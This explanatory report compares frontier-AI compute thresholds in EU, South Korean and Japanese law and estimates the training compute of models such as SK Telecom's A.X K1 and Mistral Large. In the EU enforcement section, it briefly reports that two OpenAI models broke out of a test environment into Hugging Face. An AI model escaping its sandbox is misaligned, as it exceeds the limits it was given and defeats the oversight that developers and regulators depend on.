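# Whether Korean, Japanese and European AI Models Fall Under Their Own Frontier AI Rules

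## What makes a model subject to frontier duties in the EU, South Korea and Japan

The European Union and South Korea each have a law that places extra safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and both laws identify those models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, but it sets no compute threshold. Companies in all three places train large models, some with public money, in the hope of depending less on American and Chinese ones. Whether the rules cover these homegrown models (models from a company based in the jurisdiction whose rules are at issue) depends as much on calculating their training compute as on interpreting the law.

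Few models developed in the EU, South Korea or Japan meet their own jurisdiction's test for frontier duties. Japan has no such test, and the South Korean ministry in charge has said that no model meets South Korea's. Some European models might meet the EU's, chiefly those from the French company Mistral AI, but judging whether they do usually requires estimates because developers seldom publish the figure that the law uses.

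### The quantities in the rules

An AI model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, plus the instructions for combining them with an input to get an output. Developers set the parameters through training. For a language model, the developer feeds in text cut up into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Large language models have billions of parameters, sometimes more than a trillion, and are trained on trillions of tokens.

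A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

These thresholds are total numbers of floating-point operations. They are easy to mistake for speeds because engineers rate chips in floating-point operations *per second* and use nearly the same abbreviation. *EU AI Act*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, wrongly gives the EU thresholds in operations per second, and *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, does the same for the Korean threshold. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of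 Nvidia's H100, would need some 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would need twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. At that 40% rate, they would need nine or ten months to reach 10^26.

"Frontier duties" below means the extra safety duties a developer owes once a model or system meets the EU or Korean test. Both laws also impose many other duties, such as those on labelling and risky uses, that apply regardless of training compute.

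### The EU: a capability test with a compute presumption

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for models have two levels, and the frontier duties are in the upper one.

The lower level covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. As Quinn Emanuel summarises them, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. But according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model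 below that figure may still qualify and one above it may not, depending on its generality, which the guidelines leave undefined. For instance, a model that only plays chess or only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP.

Providers at this level must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. The 10^23 threshold is low by current standards, and most of the models relevant to this report easily exceed it.

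The upper level is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", as evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under the article's next paragraph, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

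The test is therefore what a model can do, and training compute is evidence of that. The compute threshold seems to have been meant to be provisional. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a European Commission Q&A, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it, though the July 2026 text still has the original number.

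As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers models further and further from the frontier. Quinn Emanuel already complains that some models have exceeded or may exceed 10^25 without being nearly as large as the well-known ones, and that their makers still bear the compliance costs. A European developer can therefore fall under the presumption without rivalling OpenAI or Google. If the Commission had raised the threshold as the leading models grew, the question of whether homegrown European models are covered might hardly arise.

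#### Below and above the line

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be subject to frontier duties if the Commission designates it. The Commission considers criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute, and Quinn Emanuel also lists the number of registered users. A model trained with relatively little compute could therefore qualify if it has very many users. In practice, the threshold mostly determines who must act first. The developer of a model above it must notify the Commission, while for a model below it someone, usually the Commission, must show that the model is capable or influential enough.

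A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or before training if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will meet it. Developers therefore have to keep a running count of the computing operations they use in training. The Commission first learns about most models from the companies that train them.

The developer can contest the classification in the notification itself. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk. The guidelines ask for evidence of the model's achieved or expected capabilities, such as benchmark results or forecasts from scaling analyses (projections from smaller training runs). They also strongly advise the developer to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training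 data and the training techniques. The Commission has broad discretion in its decision, and the developer's duties still apply while it decides. After a designation decision, as opposed to a presumption, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

An outside estimate of training compute well above 10^25 FLOP indicates that the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk. The estimate cannot show whether the developer has since persuaded the Commission otherwise.

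#### The duties, and what open weights change

Providers of models with systemic risk keep the four basic duties and take on five more. Quinn Emanuel lists them as follows:

- evaluating the model, including its capabilities and propensities
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities
- taking corrective measures
- securing the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

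According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these risks concern cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights.

Many developers in Europe and Asia publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters. The Act exempts some of these providers from the first two basic duties, which are technical documentation and information for downstream companies. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The licence must permit access, use, modification and distribution, so a company that publishes its weights but charges for commercial use, or charges above a certain scale, does not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Models with systemic risk get no exemption,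 so the frontier duties apply whether the weights are open or closed.

In July 2025 the Commission also issued a voluntary code of practice to help providers show that they comply. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. A company may well sign the whole code without having such a model, because a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of that chapter. The list of signatories, which includes Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha, therefore doesn't show which companies have models with systemic risk.

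#### Where enforcement stands

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate models and require access to them for that purpose, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model can be above the threshold today without its provider being in breach.

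It is less clear how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel predicted that enforcement would be collaborative rather than rigid at first. Reliance on companies' own reports has already drawn complaints. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public and downstream companies, and one for whistleblowers.

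### South Korea: three conditions at once

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with the enforcement decree that fills in its details. Article 32 of the Act contains the safety duties for very large systems, and Article 24 of the decree settles which systems those are. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Seoul law firm's account of the final decree, gives three conditions:

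1. Training the system took a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more.
2. The system applies cutting-edge AI technology.
3. It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

All three must hold. In English summaries, "large-scale AI", "high-performance AI" and "large-scale advanced AI" all refer to the resulting class. Korea's separate category of "high-impact AI", which is easy to confuse with the EU's "high impact capabilities", covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. It does not depend on training compute, so even a quite small model can fall into it.

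In the EU, a model that crosses the training-compute threshold is subject to the duties until a rebuttal succeeds, and a model below the threshold can still be covered. South Korea's Article 32 covers a system only if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and also meets two conditions that require judgement. A system trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore excluded, however capable it is. An estimate of training compute can establish that a Korean system is not covered, provided that the whole margin of error is below 10^26 FLOP, but it cannot by itself show that a system is covered.

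South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations has American precedents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as a trigger for reporting, until President Trump revoked the order, and California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses it. The Korean government cited such overseas trends, along with advances in the technology, when it chose the threshold. IAPP was more critical in January 2026, saying that the ministry had narrowed whatever rules it could not postpone so that they would reach as few companies as possible. The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". The two descriptions are similar, and both fit a threshold that is ten times the EU's and comes with two further conditions.

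#### Duties, fines and the grace period

An operator whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry published guidelines on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* says they cover how to determine whether the duty applies and to whom, continuous monitoring, internal and external reporting of safety incidents, and the submission procedure. The guidelines are a reference for companies and do not add to the law.

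The penalties for breaching Article 32 are small. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can investigate and then order the operator to stop or correct the violation, and only an operator that disobeys the order faces a fine, of at most 30 million won. That is about $20,000 at the exchange rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The maximum fine in the EU is several hundred times higher.

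The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will generally neither investigate nor fine, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The duties are still in force. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo stressed in a column under the byline of 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that the government had postponed only the sanction. Lee was writing about high-impact AI, but the same grace period covers Article 32.

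#### Changes in 2026

Changes to the Act and the decree since January have not altered the test. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported, when the July 2026 amendments took effect, that they deal mainly with public bodies' use of AI and support for groups who have difficulty using it. In mid-September, 윤's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026) still listed the three conditions as current law, with 10^26 FLOP as the first.

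안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine National Assembly bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would go further than the present law by letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act lacks a separate safety regime for such models. If the bill passed, Korea would have a power of designation similar to the Commission's, and a Korean developer might face special duties even if its model stayed below 10^26 FLOP. In early August all nine bills were still at the committee or public-notice stage.

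### Japan: no line to cross

Japan's law is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, or AI Promotion Act. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. The Act sets out general principles, followed by measures the state should take to support AI, a national AI plan, and a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

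A frontier tier would have to appear in the Act's definitions, its duties for companies or its penalties, and it appears in none of them. Article 2 defines AI-related technology by its function, as technology that artificially substitutes for human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The definition sets no numerical threshold and does not distinguish models by size or capability. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI should try to make good use of the technology and must cooperate with the government's measures. These duties are the same for a start-up with a small chatbot and a company training a trillion-parameter model. The Act contains no penalties for either company.

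The Act gives the state weaker powers. Article 13 requires it to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms. Article 16 requires it to investigate cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and then to give guidance and advice to those involved. A company that ignored the advice might suffer embarrassment, which can matter a good deal in Japan, but the Act provides no fines and no power to take a model off the market.

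Japan's closest equivalent to a frontier tier is outside the Act, in the government's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business. These set out additional principles for developers of "advanced AI systems", taken from the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 agreement led by Japan. The guidelines are voluntary, and they also describe these systems in words rather than by training compute. A Japanese developer can therefore train a model at any scale without triggering binding frontier duties under Japanese law. Imposing such duties for the largest models would require an amendment or a new statute.

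### Models that cross borders

Neither the EU nor the Korean test depends on where a developer is based. The EU test is whether the developer places the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Quinn Emanuel reads this broadly, to cover both commercial and free distribution, whether through a software package, a physical copy, a cloud service or an application programming interface (a connection through which other programs send requests to the model). On that reading, a laboratory in Seoul or Tokyo that posts its model's weights for anyone to download would seem to place them on the EU market, even if it has no European customers.

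The Korean Act also applies to conduct abroad if it affects the domestic market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations*, which describes the draft decree. The International Trade Administration therefore tells American companies that serve Korean users to check before launch whether their products fall into a regulated class. Larger companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a domestic representative.

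So a model can face a stricter test abroad than at home. Suppose a Korean company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute needed to meet Korea's first condition, so Article 32 would not apply. If the company offered the model in Europe, it would fall under the EU presumption, and the company would have two weeks to notify the Commission. A French model trained with the same amount of compute would be subject to frontier duties at home but not in Korea. Japan has no such test, so a Japanese model could face one only abroad.

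Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified model, usually when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Several Japanese companies build on other developers' models.

The table sets out the lines against which the later estimates of training compute have to stand.

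| Jurisdiction | Line (total training compute) | Effect | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, lower level | more than 10^23 FLOP | Indicates a general-purpose model, with four basic duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, upper level | more than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, open to rebuttal; the Commission can also designate models below the line | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
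| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP or more | One of three conditions, all of which must hold | 30 million won, for disobeying a corrective order |
| Japan | none | No frontier tier | none |

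## How training compute is estimated from public information

Developers that don't disclose a model's training compute often publish numbers from which outsiders can calculate it. A technical report may give the model's size and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and the length of the training run. If a developer discloses none of these, outsiders can still make a rough estimate from the model's test scores. The margin of error varies considerably between these methods.

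### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

Most of the work in training a language model consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. This is the forward pass, and it produces the prediction. A backward pass follows, in which the training algorithm traces the error in the prediction back through the model. It does two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, so that the algorithm can adjust it. The other finds how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, so that the tracing can continue into the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and the total is six for every parameter and every token:

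training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. One example model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Text used more than once in training counts each time. In another example, the developer ran 61 billion tokens through the model 164 times, so the token count in the formula is 10 trillion.

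For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters. A small component called a router picks a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and the others do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or backward pass. The guidelines define the parameter figure as the "total number of model parameters", which is right for a dense model but far too high for a mixture-of-experts model. Their more general rule, which multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each pass, also implies using only the active parameters.

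The formula omits the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute per token when the model reads longer text at once, but it adds little to the total for a large model reading short passages.

### The calculation for A.X K1

SK Telecom built A.X K1 for South Korea's state-funded model competition. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) discloses both inputs to the formula. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, because the router sends each token to only eight of 192 experts. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. So:

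6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That estimate is a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the Korean one, but it uses a rounded token count. The three stages of pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns to predict text, used 7 trillion, 1.66 trillion and 600 billion tokens. Using their total of 9.26 trillion lowers the estimate to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

With 519 billion parameters in the formula, the result would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about sixteen times too high and would put A.X K1 at three times the EU line. SK Telecom's hardware could not have performed that many operations. The company used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, so each chip would have had to average 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second. An H200's rated speed is about 10^15 in the usual 16-bit arithmetic and about 2 × 10^15 in coarser 8-bit arithmetic.

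### Counting chips and time

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

The manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed. Developers sometimes disclose the number of chips and the training time, often as a single figure in "GPU hours" (one chip running for one hour). Analysts usually have to assume a value for utilisation, the share of peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) assumes 30–50% when estimating the cost of training runs.

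A wrong assumption can make a compute estimate much too high. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 GPU hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, it estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The counting formula would give the same result only if the developer had used more than 100 trillion training tokens, about three times as many as in any other example in the annex. Probably either the utilisation was far below 50% or some of the GPU hours went on something other than training the model itself.

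SK Telecom's own measurements show how much utilisation can vary on the same chips. In its first configuration, each H200 performed 95 trillion operations a second. Engineers then changed how they divided the model among the chips, which raised the speed to 261 trillion. With 8-bit arithmetic and one further optimisation it reached 302 trillion. Measured against the 16-bit peak, utilisation rose from about 10% to about 31%. The choice of peak matters too, since an outsider who used the 8-bit peak with the same assumed utilisation would get double the total. (EU accounting gives no discount for 8-bit arithmetic. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.)

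| Calculation for A.X K1 | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, active parameters | 33 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, both disclosed | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SK Telecom's advance budget | 1,024 chips, 75 days, 384 trillion operations a second per chip, all planned | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware, measured speed | 1,536 chips, 73 days, 302 trillion operations a second per chip, all disclosed | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
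| Hardware, assumed utilisation | Same chips and days, with 40% of the 16-bit peak assumed | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Counting, total parameters (wrong) | 519 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, both disclosed | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two hardware results for the actual run are probably too high. SK Telecom started with 1,024 chips and added the rest after several days, when training proved slower than planned. It was still tuning the system after that, and the calculation doesn't account for interruptions. The counting result is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on how well the chips ran. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have been off by a factor of almost two, but would still have put A.X K1 below both thresholds.

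Sometimes the only public information about a training run's compute is what the run cost. In those cases Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, divides the cost by the price of renting chips to get chip-hours. Reported costs tend to be vague. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP from comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and that range covers nearly the whole gap between the EU and Korean thresholds.

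### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. When a developer has disclosed too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using results from models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

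Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Some estimates wrongly put models above the EU threshold, so a regulator relying on scores would have presumed that those models posed systemic risk. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. One of Meta's Llama 3 models took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2 × 10^25.

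Training methods also improve, so a newer model reaches a given score with less compute, and curves fitted to older models overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI withheld a benchmark estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because this extra computation raises their scores without adding to training compute. This exclusion is a serious limitation in 2026, when most leading models reason this way. A.X K1 has a "thinking" mode that users can switch on.

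Epoch AI grades its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Most high-precision estimates are based on parameters and data or on detailed hardware information, while those based on benchmark scores are low-precision. For several speculative models, Epoch AI gives no figure and says only that the developer probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

### What the law counts

All three methods usually estimate only pre-training compute, but the legal totals include more. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of selected examples. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters.

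A developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by AI models, if the data are not publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and discards all but the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it makes a model by merging the parameters of several others, it must include the compute used to train them. SK Telecom merged models on a small scale when it fine-tuned two copies of A.X K1, one for reasoning and one for direct answers, and blended them in a ratio of four to one.

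The Commission lets providers leave out:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, where only the human researchers learned something
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs or behaviour the new model learns to imitate
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers
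- calculations repeated only to save memory

The list doesn't cover a main training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy. Under the general rule, the lost work should not count, since nothing from it survives in the finished model. A log of chip use would still include that work unless the developer removed it.

A provider must document its assumptions but may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%, a level of accuracy that few outside estimates reach.

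South Korea's rules for counting training compute are less settled. The draft safety guidelines specify when to measure cumulative compute, what to include and how to calculate it, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a summary by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. According to Baker Botts, the permitted methods are theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. Theoretical estimation corresponds roughly to the counting method and hardware logs to the hardware method, except that a developer with logs can measure its utilisation.

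The ministry has also drafted a binding notice. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a filing from a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quotes the relevant article. Under the article, all training-related computation counts, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but an operator may exclude computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in performance. That exception seems to cover most failed runs and experiments, much as in the EU. BSA objects that the draft never defines a material contribution. Its members would benefit from a narrow definition, but the complaint is fair because the draft gives no way to tell whether, for example, an abandoned run counts if it revealed which training data to drop.

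### Reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training

The counting formula needs more terms to approach the legal total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so the FLOP used to produce synthetic data is about 2 × the generating model's active parameters × the number of tokens generated. If models with 7 billion parameters generated 3 trillion tokens for A.X K1, that would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pre-training compute. If the developer discarded nine samples for every one it kept, the share would rise to about 20%.

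Fine-tuning usually adds little training compute. SK Telecom lists about 7.5 million examples in its two main fine-tuning datasets. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, a generous assumption, one pass would add less than 1% to the total.

Reinforcement learning can use far more compute. The model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six more, for a total of about eight. The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, but its compute belongs in the total because it updates the parameters directly. The compute used to generate attempts that the developer discards would presumably count as well, as it does for discarded synthetic data.

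The pre-training figure that developers publish includes none of those tokens. If a company uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the basic formula gives only half the total. A model estimated at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then have actually used 1.2 × 10^25, and the EU presumption would apply to it.

A.X K1's reinforcement learning would have needed about 7.5 trillion tokens to use as much compute as pre-training, and about 30 trillion to bring the total to the EU threshold. SK Telecom used it only to improve how the model follows instructions. The schedule also limits the total. The whole project took about four months, and if all 1,536 chips had run at their best measured speed throughout, they would have performed 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. SK Telecom would have needed many more chips to reach it, whether for synthetic data or anything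 else.

### How large an error changes the verdict

An error in the estimate changes the conclusion only if it is larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold. For A.X K1, the true total would have to be five times the estimate to reach the EU threshold and fifty times to reach the Korean one. A conclusion based on an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be much less secure, because the true total would have to be only 25% higher to reach the EU threshold.

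For each method, the table gives the range of estimates that are too close to the threshold to show whether a model exceeds it. The counting row uses the Commission's 30% margin. The hardware row allows for an error of a factor of two, which is about what assuming 40% utilisation produces for A.X K1. The benchmark row uses the upper end of Epoch AI's interval.

| Method | Allowance for error | EU line in doubt | Korean line in doubt |
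|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with parameters and tokens disclosed | 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hardware, with utilisation assumed | factor of 2 | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Benchmark scores | factor of 5 | 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

These ranges assume that the estimate covers all the compute that counts toward the thresholds. If it covers only pre-training, the lower limits must be lowered further. For example, if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, a counting estimate as low as about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would leave it unclear whether the model crossed the EU threshold.

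## Mistral and the EU threshold

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU developer most likely to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It publishes the size of its large models and, for the last two, the number of chips, but not the total training compute, which the Act uses. Its newest model, Mistral Large 4, is probably above the threshold, and Large 3 is probably below it. The estimates for Mistral Large and Large 2 are above the threshold, but not by enough to be sure.

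### Mistral Large and Large 2

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Mistral Large (February 2024) at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Large 2 (July 2024) at 2.1 × 10^25, and grades both estimates as low-precision. These two models are the only ones from an EU-based company in Epoch's 2025 list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large from the known cost of training, the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charges for renting chips, and an assumed utilisation. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 7.6 million chip-hours. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour, or its chips ran at 36% of peak, the total would drop to about 10^25, the EU threshold. A discount on the list price would raise the total, while any money spent on experiments that don't count would lower it. So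 the estimate can't show which side of the threshold Mistral Large is on.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Large 2 on what it knew about Mistral Large, details of the training cluster, and benchmark scores. Any mistake about Mistral Large therefore carries over to Large 2, and the benchmark scores add a large error.

The counting formula provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate for Large 2. Mistral lists the model at 123 billion parameters, all of them active, so its training would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 13.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 28 trillion. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the same week, and Epoch AI's figure for that model implies between 15 and 16 trillion tokens. Training Large 2 on that many tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but 15% fewer would have kept it under the threshold. Large 2 was therefore probably above the threshold, though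 less clearly than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a summary for lawyers, leaves out that uncertainty and cites Epoch AI for the statement that Large 2 had already crossed the threshold.

The threshold may never matter legally for the July 2024 version of Mistral Large 2, which Mistral retired on 30 March 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models applied. However, Mistral had released the weights under a research licence, and retiring a model from the company's own service doesn't remove the copies that others can download. If offering those weights still counts as keeping the model on the EU market, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply or stop offering them. That deadline covers only models from before August 2025, so Mistral's later models get no transition period.

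### Large 3

Mistral (2025) announced Large 3 on 2 December 2025 as a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, trained from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. That is half of what each method needs. The counting method lacks the number of tokens, and the hardware method lacks the training time and the utilisation. It is still possible to calculate how large the missing numbers would have to be for the model to reach the threshold:

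10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

10^25 ÷ (3,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 8.4 million seconds, or 98 days

The second line uses the H200's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The run would cross the threshold in 78 days at 50% utilisation, or in 128 days at the best speed SK Telecom measured on the same type of chip.

Forty-one trillion tokens is about four times what SK Telecom used for A.X K1. This is possible, but it would be a very large dataset for a 2025 model. Mistral reportedly trained Large 4 in about two months. If Large 3 also took two months, its training compute at 40% utilisation would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to 25 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount of text, so the two methods are at least consistent. Allowing for a factor-of-two error, the range is roughly 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Large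 3 is probably below the EU threshold, but the upper end of the range is above it.

Work after pre-training could narrow the gap. When Mistral released Large 3, it promised a reasoning version, and reasoning models usually need a lot of reinforcement learning. If pre-training took 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, reaching 10^25 would take about 12 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, at eight operations per active parameter per token. Synthetic data matters less, because a model of Large 3's size would use only 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens.

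Mistral could settle most of this by publishing a token count, but its policy is to keep such information private. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it does not communicate on its training datasets. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) lists no information on pre-training data, no training code and no preprint. NVIDIA's model page, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, also marks the training data as undisclosed.

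The public summary of training content that the AI Act requires doesn't help much either. Its template offers three bands for the amount of text, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller relative of Large 3, selects that band. If Large 3 were in the same band, its training compute could be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP or well above the threshold.

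### Medium 3.5

The training compute of Mistral Medium 3.5 can't be estimated from public information, because no token count, chip count or training time seems to be available. *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the model card presents it as a general-purpose AI model. ConductAtlas labels this an inference from context, and a general-purpose model could be above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

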